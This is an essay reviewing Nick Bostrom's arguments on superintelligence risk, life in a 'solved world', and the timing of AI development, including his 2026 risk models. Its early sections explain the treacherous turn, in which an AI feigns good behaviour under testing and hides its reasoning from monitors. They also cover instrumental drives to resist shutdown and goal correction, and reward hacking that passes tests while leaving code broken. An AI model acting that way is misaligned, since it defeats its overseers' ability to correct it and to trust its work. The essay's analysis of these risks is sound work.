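# Nick Bostrom on superintelligence: from the warnings of Superintelligence (2014) to Deep Utopia (2024) and after

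## What Superintelligence argued about danger, benefit and timing

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who studies the long-term future of humanity, especially how advanced artificial intelligence may affect it. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University with money from the futurist James Martin (Khatchadourian, 2015, *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile in The New Yorker). The institute closed in 2024, and Bostrom now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

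Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) became a bestseller, recommended by Elon Musk and Bill Gates, and many readers came to know him as the philosopher of AI doom. In 2023 he told an interviewer that it would be tragic if advanced AI never arrived. A year later he published *Deep Utopia*, about a "solved world" where superintelligence is safe, well governed and well used, so that no practical problem needs human effort. In a 2026 paper he argued that people now alive might do well to accept even a high risk of catastrophe to get advanced AI. Many commentators say he has changed his mind, but Bostrom says his underlying views are the same. Judging who is right requires knowing what he believed in 2014, which was more complicated than his reputation suggests.

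A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that is as capable as humans in all areas. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. In 2014 Bostrom mostly used the broader term "control problem", which also covers ways of confining a system whose aims nobody trusts. An existential risk is a risk that humanity goes extinct or is permanently locked into a far worse future than was possible. Permanent relinquishment means that nobody ever builds superintelligence, because of a lasting ban or stigma.

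Much of the disagreement about timing depends on which of two moral views is applied. The impersonal view counts all possible future people, including those who may never exist. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now (in the book it also covers people who will come to exist whatever anyone decides). Bostrom estimates that the reachable universe, if no one else lives in it, could support at least 10^58 human lives in the form of minds run on computers. On the impersonal view, even a small gain in the chance of reaching such a future outweighs a fifty-year delay to make superintelligence safer. On the person-affecting view, most of the people who count would die during that delay.

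### Why catastrophe is the default outcome

Chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* is titled "Is the default outcome doom?" The default outcome is what Bostrom expects if someone builds superintelligence without first solving the control problem. In a later interview with Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, he summarized the worry by saying that the rise of *Homo sapiens* went badly for the Neanderthals, so there is reason for concern about making something that outstrips humans as humans outstripped the great apes. The full argument has more parts, and each could be wrong independently of the others.

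Much of the early criticism did not address those parts. Khatchadourian quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, on a "Frankenstein complex", and another researcher who compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. At the time, robots could barely open doors. These replies were about how far off the danger was, and objecting to Bostrom's premises would take separate arguments. AI has since come much closer to the kind he described.

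Bostrom starts with how quickly AI might go from human level to superintelligence, a passage he calls the "takeoff". An AI able to do AI research could improve its own design, and the improved version could do the same better, which might lead to an "intelligence explosion". If the world already has far more computing power than the first such system needs, the system can expand at once. If the takeoff is fast or even moderately fast, Bostrom thinks one project will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody else, including a rival six months behind, could stop it from shaping the future as it liked.

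This premise depends the most on facts about engineering. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a critical talk that shares the book's title, lists the beliefs the argument requires, including that an electronic mind could redesign itself and move into the new design without relearning everything at a human pace. It might not be able to. Experiments take time, factories take longer, and if each round of improvement lasts months, competitors can copy it or catch up. Bostrom concedes the point by tying the decisive lead to a fast or medium takeoff. A slow takeoff would leave several powerful systems in several hands instead of a single unstoppable AI. Such a world could still go wrong if those systems had bad aims, and Bostrom devotes a chapter to worlds with several powerful systems.

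Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A machine with a great deal of that skill might understand human morality perfectly and still be unmoved by it. Talking to Fitch, Bostrom gave the example of psychopaths, some of whom understand other people very well and use that understanding to manipulate them.

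The orthogonality thesis is hard to fault as a claim about what is possible, but the argument for doom also needs bad goals to be likely. Bostrom therefore adds that a crude goal, such as calculating digits of pi, is much easier to program than human flourishing, so a team in a hurry will install something crude unless it makes a special effort. That was a natural way to picture the work in 2014, but developers of today's language models write no final goal into the code. They train a network on an enormous quantity of human writing and then reward the behaviour they like, and the network acquires human concepts along with its skill. It is therefore no longer obvious that an alien goal is easier to produce. Still, a system that has learned what people value may not value the same things, just as a psychopath can understand other people's values without sharing them. Orthogonality allows for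 bad goals, but how often they arise depends on the details of training.

Bostrom then argues that people can predict some of an AI's behavior without knowing its final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, certain intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An agent has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot advance its goal if it no longer exists. It also has a reason to resist having its goal corrected, because it would then stop working toward the original one. Finally, it has a reason to seek better technology, greater intelligence and more resources, since these help with nearly any goal.

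Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI that manages a factory and has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Given enough power, it turns first the Earth and then ever larger parts of the universe into paperclips. People are a possible threat to its plan and are made of atoms it can use, so it would have reason to destroy them even without hating them. Limiting the goal to exactly one million paperclips would not remove the danger, he argues, because the AI could never be perfectly sure it had succeeded. It would have a reason to keep counting and inspecting the paperclips, and to build ever more computers to check its own reasoning.

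The example depends on a particular kind of agent, one that cares about a single result, gives no weight to effort or side effects, and will use up a galaxy to raise its confidence from very high to slightly higher. An agent with many competing aims, or with a settled habit of finishing a job and stopping, would not act like that. Bostrom allows for this, saying that the AI has no reason to stop unless its motivation is of a special kind or its goal penalises sweeping effects on the world. The strength of the argument therefore depends on whether restraint is a rare feature that engineers must discover and install or a common one that ordinary training produces. Convergence also weakens when an agent has equally strong rivals, because trying to take everything may then lose it more than it gains. The thesis seems to me best read as a warning about systems built to pursue large, open-ended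 aims over long periods, which people have strong commercial reasons to build.

Bostrom argues that testing an AI in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaves well is not a reliable safeguard. An unfriendly AI that is clever enough will behave as well as a friendly one, because good behaviour gets it released, and will show its real aims only when it has grown too strong for anyone to resist. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. He imagines decades in which driverless cars and military robots cause fewer accidents as they get smarter, until everybody has concluded that smarter AI is safer. That conclusion is correct for weak systems but stops being true, without warning, when systems become strong.

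Deception is a skill, however, and skills usually develop in stages. Some AIs should fall between those that cannot deceive their makers and those that do so flawlessly. They would try and get caught, and those failures would be a warning. Bostrom says that a smart enough AI would expect surveillance and adjust even its private thinking, but this does not account for the earlier AIs that deceive badly. His second version of the treacherous turn is a better reply, because it involves no early plot for a monitor to find. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy does excellent work for years, because that is the best method it knows. Then it becomes capable enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve this more reliably.

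AI systems that learn from reward sometimes exploit flaws in how their work is graded. For example, an AI rewarded for code that passes a set of tests may learn to get round the tests while leaving the code broken. This supports the fear that training can teach a system to satisfy its grader instead of serving the people it is supposed to serve. It is not evidence of a plan to seize power, and it does not help settle the question of a decisive lead.

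### A conditional claim without a probability

Together, the premises support a conditional conclusion rather than a flat prediction that AI will kill everyone. If one superintelligence gains a decisive lead, and if nobody has taken special care over its goals, its pursuit of resources could easily end in human extinction. Bostrom calls this "a plausible default outcome" and adds that the reasoning has loose ends. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) formally maps the book's argument and treats the intelligence explosion as a serious possibility, with catastrophe a plausible default if it happens.

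Bostrom doubts that developers can be relied on to meet this condition, partly because of competition. He describes a model in which several teams race to build the first superintelligence and work on safety slows a team down. If all the teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, and in equilibrium no team puts any effort into safety. More competitors increase the danger, and so does better information about who is ahead. The model is a worst case, and the danger is lower when the teams differ in ability. But it explains why he thought the default outcome was a real danger even among people who know about the problem.

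Bostrom attaches no probability of doom to his argument about the default outcome. A 20% risk of extinction appears in an endnote, but only as a number he says he picked arbitrarily to illustrate a calculation. He comes closest to an estimate of his own when he comments on a survey in which experts rated the likely long-term effects of human-level machine intelligence. He describes his outlook as "more polarized" than theirs, with an extremely good or an extremely bad result somewhat more likely than anything in between, but does not say which extreme he thinks is more likely. The experts' median date for an even chance of human-level machines was 2040, and Bostrom thought they gave too little probability to later dates. In the preface, he warns that many of the book's points are probably wrong.

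Bostrom gave no numerical estimate of the danger in 2014, so nobody can measure a later change in his estimate by comparing numbers.

### Which dangerous technology should come first

Superintelligence gives the extremely good outcome fewer pages than the bad one, but it is present throughout. In the book's last sentence, Bostrom writes that humanity's principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective", is to reduce existential risk and reach a course that leads to "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment". The endowment is all the matter and energy that our descendants could one day reach. The control problem matters so much to him because of what solving it would make possible. He found this hard to convey, and told Fitch that he sometimes feels he is living in a room with a low ceiling when he tries to describe what could be achieved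 if things go right.

Bostrom had written about the benefits of superintelligence before the 2014 book. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) says that it is hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or help to solve, and mentions disease, poverty and ageing. It also asks whether people should speed up or delay the development of superintelligence. Bostrom reasoned that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to take that risk at some point. But humanity can choose whether to develop superintelligence before or after advanced nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule). A superintelligence could protect people from the misuse of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not protect them from a superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first, people therefore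 face only its dangers, rather than those of nanotechnology as well. He concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" would minimize the total risk.

The paper's page on Bostrom's website now describes it as an argument for solving the alignment problem before anyone creates superintelligence. That is a fair account of the paper's central part, which is about giving the machine a friendly top goal, but it leaves out the paper's call for haste.

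An example with invented numbers shows how the ordering argument works. Suppose superintelligence carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, advanced biotechnology and nanotechnology carry 5% each, and a safe superintelligence would eliminate the other two risks. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 10%. If it comes last, humanity has to survive all three. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 81.2%, so the total risk is about 18.8%.

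If superintelligence arrives last, the other two technologies will already have added 9.75 percentage points of risk. Waiting might make AI safer, but to keep the total below 10%, it would have to cut AI's own risk from 10% to less than about 0.3%, which is a lot to expect from any delay.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If the risk from AI is 30% and the other figures stay the same, developing superintelligence last is safer if the wait brings its risk below about 22%, which a few decades of research might well do. The more dangerous one thinks superintelligence is, the weaker the case for developing it first, provided that waiting really does reduce the risk.

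In 2014, Bostrom repeated the ordering argument and said there could be a case for hastening superintelligence even if it were the riskiest technology of all. His main reservation was that the argument assumes AI would be equally risky whenever it came. He saw quite strong reasons to think the risk would fall over several decades. Work on the control problem had barely begun, and more time would mean more progress, which he called a very strong consideration against extremely early arrival. Wars might also become rarer and international cooperation easier.

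Bostrom also separated the order in which technologies arrive from the date when superintelligence arrives. What he calls state risks, such as asteroids or a standing risk of nuclear war, grow with every year that humanity is exposed to them. A step risk comes from passing through a transition, and it depends mostly on how well people have prepared. If superintelligence is delayed by ten years and no other dangerous technology overtakes it, the delay adds only ten years of state risk, which Bostrom judged very small. In the earlier example, if the decade adds half a percentage point of state risk and lowers the danger from AI from 10% to 8%, the total falls to about 8.5%. One can therefore want superintelligence to come before nanotechnology but later than it otherwise would, and this was roughly Bostrom's position on the impersonal view. He thought faster progress in computer hardware was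 probably undesirable, because it would shorten the time for preparation.

Others doubted that waiting adds so little risk. *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of this part of the book, reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei based on the "Great Filter", the name for whatever keeps the visible universe empty of advanced civilisations. If the obstacle lies ahead of humanity, the present may be more dangerous than it looks. On the other side, Bostrom himself notes that facing a less baffling technology first might force countries to build better institutions and so prepare them for superintelligence. AI systems well short of superintelligence can also speed up biology and engineering, in which case the dangers would overlap and nobody could choose which to face first.

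All of this assumes the impersonal view. Near the end of the same chapter, Bostrom briefly considers the person-affecting view, which changes nearly all of it. Almost everyone now alive will be dead within a century unless medicine changes radically. A superintelligence that went well could almost certainly keep people alive and healthy for as long as they wished, so each year of delay means that some of them will die before it arrives. On this view, faster hardware, which he had just judged undesirable, is desirable, and he thinks the personal benefit probably outweighs any added existential risk.

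In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom supposes that 1% of the population dies each year and that the intelligence explosion carries a 20% risk of extinction, a figure he chose arbitrarily. Bringing the explosion forward by a year might then be worth a rise in the risk to 21%. (The exact break-even figure is 20.8%, since the people whom the earlier date saves from ordinary death must still survive the explosion.) But he argues that because deaths fall mostly on the old and the frail, most people face much less than a 1% chance of dying in any given year. When the explosion is a year away, most of them would gladly wait another year to make it one percentage point safer. The next year's population would reason the same way, so superintelligence would never arrive, even though everyone who ever lived agreed that it should arrive at some point. Bostrom thought that in reality failures of coordination,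 poor foresight or a concern for things other than personal survival would probably prevent such an endless pause.

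## What Deep Utopia argues about life in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, published a decade after *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2024) wrote more than 500 pages about what happens if superintelligence goes well. He starts by supposing a solved world, in which alignment has worked, nobody is using the machines for war or oppression, and people in general share the benefits. He then asks what would be left for anyone to do.

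Bostrom does not argue that a solved world will happen. He told the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, in a conversation that appears in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, that the book "brackets" alignment, governance and the ethical treatment of digital minds so that it can ask what comes afterwards. He also said that such a world might come fairly soon after superintelligence if things go well. The writer Calum Chace treats the solved world as an assumption about the foreseeable future and finds it implausible, because solving one problem has always revealed several more. That is a reasonable objection to a forecast, but it does little to weaken a supposition.

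### Losing the job and losing the point

The solved world has reached what Bostrom calls technological maturity, where control over nature is close to the maximum possible. Some things would still be scarce. If two billionaires each want the longest yacht in the world, economic growth cannot satisfy both.

If machines do every job better and more cheaply than people, hardly anyone can earn money by working. Bostrom calls this loss of paid work shallow redundancy. Billionaires may still want more money, but they could not get it by working. A few jobs might survive because customers want a human to do them. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom suggested priests, prostitutes and politicians as examples.

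The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that people four to eight times richer would scarcely need to work. Bostrom told Greenberg that people work perhaps 25% less and have taken most of the gains as extra consumption, much of it to keep up with the neighbours. For a world without jobs, Bostrom recommends a culture of leisure in which people learn to get more out of art, sport, nature, games and conversation. He considers the problem of life without jobs "relatively superficial", according to a review of *Deep Utopia* by the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024).

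Most of the book is about deep redundancy, in which nearly all effort loses its practical point. Much of what people do in their free time is also a means to an end. They run to stay healthy, browse shops to find things they like, and study to learn. If machines can deliver these results sooner and better, the reasons for doing these things disappear. Bostrom calls this condition "post-instrumental". He compares everyday necessities, such as earning the rent or brushing one's teeth, to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft parts together, and asks whether people without such necessities would turn into "contented pleasure blobs".

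Technological maturity would also let people reshape human nature at will, including their own moods, desires and abilities. Bostrom calls this power over oneself "autopotency". It is separate from redundancy, since people could be useless without being able to change how they feel about it. With autopotency, somebody who despairs at being useless could remove the despair. But the same power creates many of the short cuts that make effort pointless.

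Deep redundancy extends even to exercise. In one of the book's examples, microscopic robots condition a person's body during sleep, so anyone who runs for health or looks no longer has a reason to. Technology that adjusts moods could also supply the good feeling that comes from running. The only reason left is that the runner values running itself and would feel cheated by getting the fitness and the feeling without it. Learning would take longer to become redundant. To put a new language directly into someone's brain, a machine would have to read millions or even trillions of synapses, work out what they encode, and alter them without damaging the person's knowledge or personality. Bostrom told Bi that this is a task for mature superintelligence.

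In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman recounts *Deep Utopia*'s argument that loving parents might give up raising their own children. A robot could be better than they are at teaching a child to read, and would never lose patience. On this argument, parents who sometimes snap at the child but insist on doing the job themselves would be acting selfishly. Lederman is not sure this is right. Many of a child's daily needs are small, and the good of caring for each other might outweigh the drawback of doing it somewhat worse than a robot.

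Bostrom also told Bi that replacing a parent with a better machine would lose the value of continuing an existing relationship, and that this might matter even if nobody noticed the swap. A machine could take over the practical work of parenting, but it is unclear how much of that work the relationship depends on. A parent who handed over every meal, lesson and sleepless night would have few occasions left to be a parent. Chace also notes from the book that raising children would fill only a small part of a very long life.

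### Bostrom's answer, one good at a time

Bostrom begins with an empty future and adds one good thing after another. He first sets aside the benefit of ending present human and animal suffering, although he told Greenberg that this might be reason enough to want such a world.

Pleasure is the first item on Bostrom's list. He thinks people dismiss it too quickly because they picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress, and that many would change their minds if they could try the pleasures that mature technology could offer. He finds pleasure intellectually uninteresting but says it may be the most important item.

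Bostrom then adds what he calls the texture of experience, meaning whatever experience the pleasure accompanies. People could enjoy contemplating beauty, understanding a truth or admiring goodness, and enhanced minds would let them do so far more fully than anyone can now. Some religious traditions similarly describe heaven as the contemplation of a perfectly good God.

So far these people are only having experiences, so Bostrom adds activities worth doing for their own sake, such as making art or playing games. Many of these activities need a goal, and people can invent one if the world no longer provides it. Bostrom calls an invented goal an artificial purpose, and his usual example is golf. Nobody has a practical need to get a ball into eighteen holes. Golfers adopt that aim along with a rule that they may use only a club, so dropping the ball in by hand would not count. Similarly, somebody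 in a solved world could aim to climb a mountain unaided, which a machine could not do for them.

Some people will want a purpose they did not make up, and Bostrom thinks other people can provide one. If a friend you care about wants you to do something yourself, only you can satisfy that wish. In Greenberg's example, an AI might write a better wedding speech, but the couple may be disappointed if the speaker put no thought into it. Traditions can give whole communities a purpose in the same way, because a community that built robots to perform its rituals would not really have kept its traditions alive.

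Bostrom expects such reasons to matter more once the urgent ones have gone. He calls them "quiet values" and compares them to stars, which are there all day but can't be seen until the sun goes down. He argues that it makes sense to pay little attention to honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape while there are diseases to cure and injustices to fight, but that in a solved world it would make sense to care about them a great deal. The comparison holds only if the quiet values are important in themselves and people have been overlooking them. If they are trivial, people in a solved world would be talking themselves into caring about them because nothing better was left.

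### Purpose, meaning, interest and fulfilment

People who worry that a solved world would be empty may have different losses in mind, and Bostrom considers them separately. He told Greenberg that purpose requires a worthwhile aim that a person must work towards over time, using his or her abilities. Purpose is the most vulnerable of the values he discusses, because a solved world would offer a short cut to almost everything. Artificial purposes and ties to other people would replace some of what was lost.

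Meaning might survive better than purpose in general. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. As Hammerton explains, Bostrom accepts that most lives in deep utopia would fail this test. But people there could still love and appreciate what is good, with better opportunities to do so than they have now, and Bostrom asks why that would not be enough. He also offers his own theory, in which meaning comes from an "encompassing transcendental purpose", one that takes up much of a person's time and energy and lies beyond everyday concerns. (Chace credits the theory to Metz, but Hammerton identifies it as Bostrom's.) On this account, a person can have a meaningful life through devotion to the good without producing any. That may be why meaning is safer than other kinds of purpose, since even a machine that can cure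 diseases for people cannot love what is good on their behalf.

Bostrom distinguishes having an interesting life from not being bored. His example is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer has rewired his own brain to delight in carving perfect chair legs and has made hundreds of thousands of them. His life is extremely boring even though he never feels bored. Autopotency, the power to reshape one's own mind, can therefore abolish boredom without making life any more interesting, and over a very long life even Shakespeare might stop being interesting. Bostrom replies that some pleasures renew themselves, so a person's 162,330th cup of tea, on a 200th birthday, may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. Life could also keep forming endless new patterns within fixed limits, like a kaleidoscope. And how interesting a life looks depends on the scale at which it is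 viewed. One person's contribution to the universe is already negligible, yet few people think this makes their lives worthless.

If fulfilment means the full use of a person's capacities, it seems less threatened. Hammerton reports that, in Bostrom's utopia, cognitive enhancement and AI-designed challenges could fully engage people's intellectual, emotional and aesthetic abilities. An enhanced person could live a more fulfilling life than anyone does today, even with nothing useful to do.

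### Whether invented purposes are hollow

Decades before *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a utopia of people who play games. One of his own characters objects that people like to build houses or do research "to some purpose" and "not just for the hell of it". Dietz (2023), in *Too Easy, Too Good, Too Late?*, makes the complaint more precise. Dietz defines a contribution as an achievement that leaves the world better than it would otherwise have been, and thinks that making contributions is an important part of a good life. In Dietz's example, the gods decide that Sisyphus's boulder may finally stay at the top of the hill, where it will become part of a temple. But they also send Heracles, who could easily push it up himself. Sisyphus can still do the work, but his doing it no longer makes a difference, and everyone in a solved world would be in the same position.

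Bostrom's appeal to other people partly escapes this objection. If the couple want a speech by their friend, the friend's effort does make a difference. But people could start manufacturing such needs. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander imagines somebody who promises to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, which gives the friend a reason to climb it. He finds this "a little gimmicky". Dietz likewise thinks it would be misguided to recreate problems for the satisfaction of solving them. The wedding speech is more convincing because the couple aren't marrying to give their friend something to do. Bostrom's answer therefore works best for attachments that people would have anyway, and it is hard to know how much of a life those could fill.

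Lederman gives a better defence of invented goals. The race to the South Pole met nobody's pressing need, and people today find value in running a marathon or learning a piece on the piano. Chess has never been more popular, although computers overtook the best human players in the 1990s. Lederman concedes that the end of needed work would be a loss, and compares it to the dying dialects of an Italian valley. The villagers can grieve for the old way of life without wanting it back, because it left them unsure of their next meal. Lederman adds that it would be odd to regret the end of other people's suffering because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero. Agatonović (2025) disagrees, arguing that meaning and value in human life are intrinsically tied to work. Unless that is true, the objection shows that a solved world would lack one important good, but it does not show that life there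 would be bad.

Alexander adds that technological maturity might ruin the games as well. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict from your genes and exercise regime exactly how much you would lift in two years, there would be little reason to hold the contest. Bostrom briefly suggests zones in which people suspend utopia, so that a climber who falls on Everest really can die. Alexander likes the idea but wonders what should happen to a climber who lies injured in a crevasse and shouts that it was all a mistake.

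### The missing verdict and the question of priority

Bostrom wrote the book as a week of lectures by an older version of himself, with students who interrupt and fables about a fox and a space heater. In the last lecture, the dean cuts him off while he is explaining the meaning of life. His students complain that the answer "got lost in the literary upholstery", and many readers agreed. Alexander enjoyed the style but was sorry that none of the stories takes place in a solved world, though he was not sure he could write one himself. A convincing story would have been evidence that lives in such a world could make sense to us, which is largely what the dispute is about.

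Bostrom defends the book by saying he never meant to argue for a thesis. He told Greenberg that he wanted to help readers think for themselves, and that he hoped people who one day have to choose a future would read the book first. This is a fair reason for not giving a verdict, but it does not answer Hammerton's more specific criticism. Bostrom suggests that great pleasure and beauty might make up for a shortage of meaning, but he doesn't explain how to weigh them against meaning, which people choosing a future would need to know.

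Hammerton also doubts that the book will persuade readers to care about deep redundancy while the world has many more pressing problems. Bostrom gives two reasons to care at the start of the book. Civilisation may soon have to choose what kind of future it wants, and an extreme case can serve as a "philosophical particle accelerator" that breaks human values into their parts. Hammerton thinks both are excellent points but complains that Bostrom never returns to them. The second reason holds up well even if nobody builds a superintelligence. People can learn something about why they exercise now from the example of the sleeping runner. The first reason depends on how soon the choice will come and whether people could put it off until they were safe, in which case most of these questions could wait.

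Bostrom told Greenberg that most of our time should go to making sure we reach a solved world and do not destroy ourselves first. He is "ultimately optimistic" that life in a post-instrumental world could be wonderful, although people might have to give up or rethink some of their values. The book contains no argument about how likely we are to reach such a world, so a reader who expects superintelligence to kill everyone could agree with all of it.

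## Bostrom's case against waiting too long, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, a few months before *Deep Utopia* came out, Florence Read of the online magazine UnHerd asked Bostrom about the best that could come of AI. He called the benefits enormous and said that "it would be tragic if we never developed advanced artificial intelligence", because he thought all paths to a really great future eventually lead through superintelligence. But he had started to worry that public alarm about AI might overshoot and lead to a "permafrost", in which AI is so stigmatized that nobody can say anything good about it and it is more or less permanently banned. He thought this unlikely, but more likely than it had seemed a year earlier.

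In the same answers Bostrom asked for more concern about AI. He told Read that AI is more dangerous than most people realise and that the best level of worry was slightly higher than the level at the time. He wanted people to reach that level and stop. He was objecting to stigma and a permanent ban, not to regulation in general, and earlier in the conversation he had spoken hopefully of testing new models before release to check that they would not help anybody make biological weapons. His fear was that people would decide to wait a thousand years. Civilisation would probably not stay on track for that long, and something else, perhaps synthetic biology, might kill everyone before they had even tried AI. (He also repeated his old argument for facing AI before biotechnology and nanotechnology.)

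In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence. Neither it nor any similar bill had become law by early December.

Bostrom did not say in 2023 how long a wait would be too long. His 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives an answer, but only from the standpoint of people now alive. It is partly a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard doom as almost certain and call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that everyone dies if nobody builds it too, since about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will follow within a few decades. He compares building superintelligence not to Russian roulette, as some critics do, but to heart surgery for a patient who might die during the operation but will die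 before long without it.

### How much risk a longer life is worth

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that if the launch goes well, medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once.

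If the bad result has probability x, launching gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, for a total of 60, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life now, the limit would rise to about 67%.

The 97% figure comes from a calculation in which people stand to win 35 times what they risk losing. The calculation assumes that the new medicine would reach everyone, which several readers doubted, and that a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year. When a reader on the forum LessWrong objected to the figure, Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable", because the model shows only that life expectancy would increase at any risk below that level.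 But he wrote in the abstract that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", so the reader's mistake is understandable.

Bostrom put two versions of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online. In the PDF on his website, he writes that it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the same sentence of the LessWrong version, he uses the weaker word "plausible", which is better because the conclusion depends on what superintelligence would do for medicine, and how soon.

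### When the waiting should stop

In practice people can also launch later, so the next model weighs each year's gain in safety against that year's ordinary deaths.

Bostrom calls the yearly death rate before the launch m0 and the rate after a successful launch m1. Here m0 is 1/40 and m1 is 1/1,400. Safety work cuts the risk at a continuous rate k. Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place as soon as the risk has fallen to

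(m0 − m1) / (m0 + k).

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, k is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 18.6%. At that level of risk, waiting another year would lower the chance of catastrophe by roughly two percentage points, but a given person would have about a 2% chance of dying before a launch that would have saved them, so the two effects cancel out. Someone who starts from a 20% risk should therefore wait 8 months, and someone who starts from 50% should wait 9.4 years.

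Very slow safety progress favours an early launch, because waiting achieves little. Very fast progress also keeps the delay short, because the work is soon done. The wait is longest when the starting risk is high and safety progress is moderate.

Bostrom then adds a 3% discount rate, which means that a person values a year of life less the further off it is. This makes the promised centuries less attractive and adds 0.03 to the bottom of the fraction. With 10% progress, the threshold falls to about 15%. The table gives some of the waits, first without discounting and then with it.

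| Risk removed per year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none / none | none / 29.1 years | 14.3 / 75.8 years |
| 10% | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 / 11.3 years | 13.8 / 15.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 / 2.6 years | 3.9 / 3.9 years | 4.6 / 4.6 years |

Discounting makes little difference when safety work goes quickly but a great deal when it goes slowly. With a 3% discount rate, an 80% starting risk and 1% progress, the best wait is about 76 years, by which time some 85% of the people now alive would be dead at the model's death rate. The wait is this long because people who care little about the distant future would rather live out an ordinary life than gamble it on a very long one. In the choice between now and never, the same discount rate lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 44%. The conclusion that people should accept extreme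 risks therefore depends heavily on how much they value life centuries from now.

The waits also get shorter if life after the launch is twice as good as life now. They get somewhat longer if people are averse to risk and value an extra decade more when they expect to live 30 years than when they expect 1,390. With both adjustments, 3% discounting, a 50% starting risk and 10% progress, the best wait is 8.4 years, and the launch still carries a 20.6% risk of killing everyone.

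In 2014 Bostrom described a population that keeps putting off the launch because one more year always looks worth it. The 2026 model does not have this flaw, though one reader of the LessWrong version suspected it did. The model's threshold stays fixed while the risk keeps falling, so each year of waiting brings the launch a year closer. Bostrom does mention that the delay could still become endless if the people who control the launch are always fairly young and healthy, since each new group may have its own reasons to wait.

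He also notes that the best launch date differs from person to person. The old, the ill and the poor have less to lose and often less time, so they should usually want an earlier launch. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore move faster. A slower policy would follow if seventy years made a full life and later years added little, because the young would then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects the idea that later years add little. He argues that people undervalue late life because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch would remove.

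### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the model so far, Bostrom has assumed that somebody could launch superintelligence today and that safety work proceeds at a constant speed. He next separates the years before anyone can build AGI from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of that pause, because researchers can then study the real system and use its abilities in their work.

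In his main scenarios, researchers remove risk at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months of the pause and 25% for the following year. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% for five years and finally to 2%. Researchers therefore remove almost half of the remaining risk in the first 1.3 years, which would take more than twelve years at 5% a year. Bostrom sums up the practical lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should get to AGI quickly, then be ready to slow down before they deploy it.

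Suppose that AGI is five years away, that launching it today would carry a 50% risk of extinction, and that safety work removes 5% of that risk each year until AGI arrives. The best pause before launch is then 1.3 years, which leaves a risk of about 20%. If people could build AGI at once, Bostrom finds that they should do so and still pause for 1.3 years before launch, when the risk would be about 26%. People alive today would get the new medicine five years sooner, but everyone would face about six more percentage points of extinction risk. If the starting risk is 80% in the same scenario, there is no reason to hurry, and the best pause grows to 2.2 years.

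The advice to hurry depends on the size of the burst of safety progress, which is an assumption. In the model, the burst is the same size whether researchers have had five years to prepare or none. If they need years of earlier work to know what to look for in the finished system, hurrying would make the burst smaller. The advice also requires somebody to stop when the time comes. Bostrom would prefer the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because this kind of pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leader, whoever it is, is only a few months ahead. A lead that short might cover the first 3.6 months but not the whole 1.3 years.

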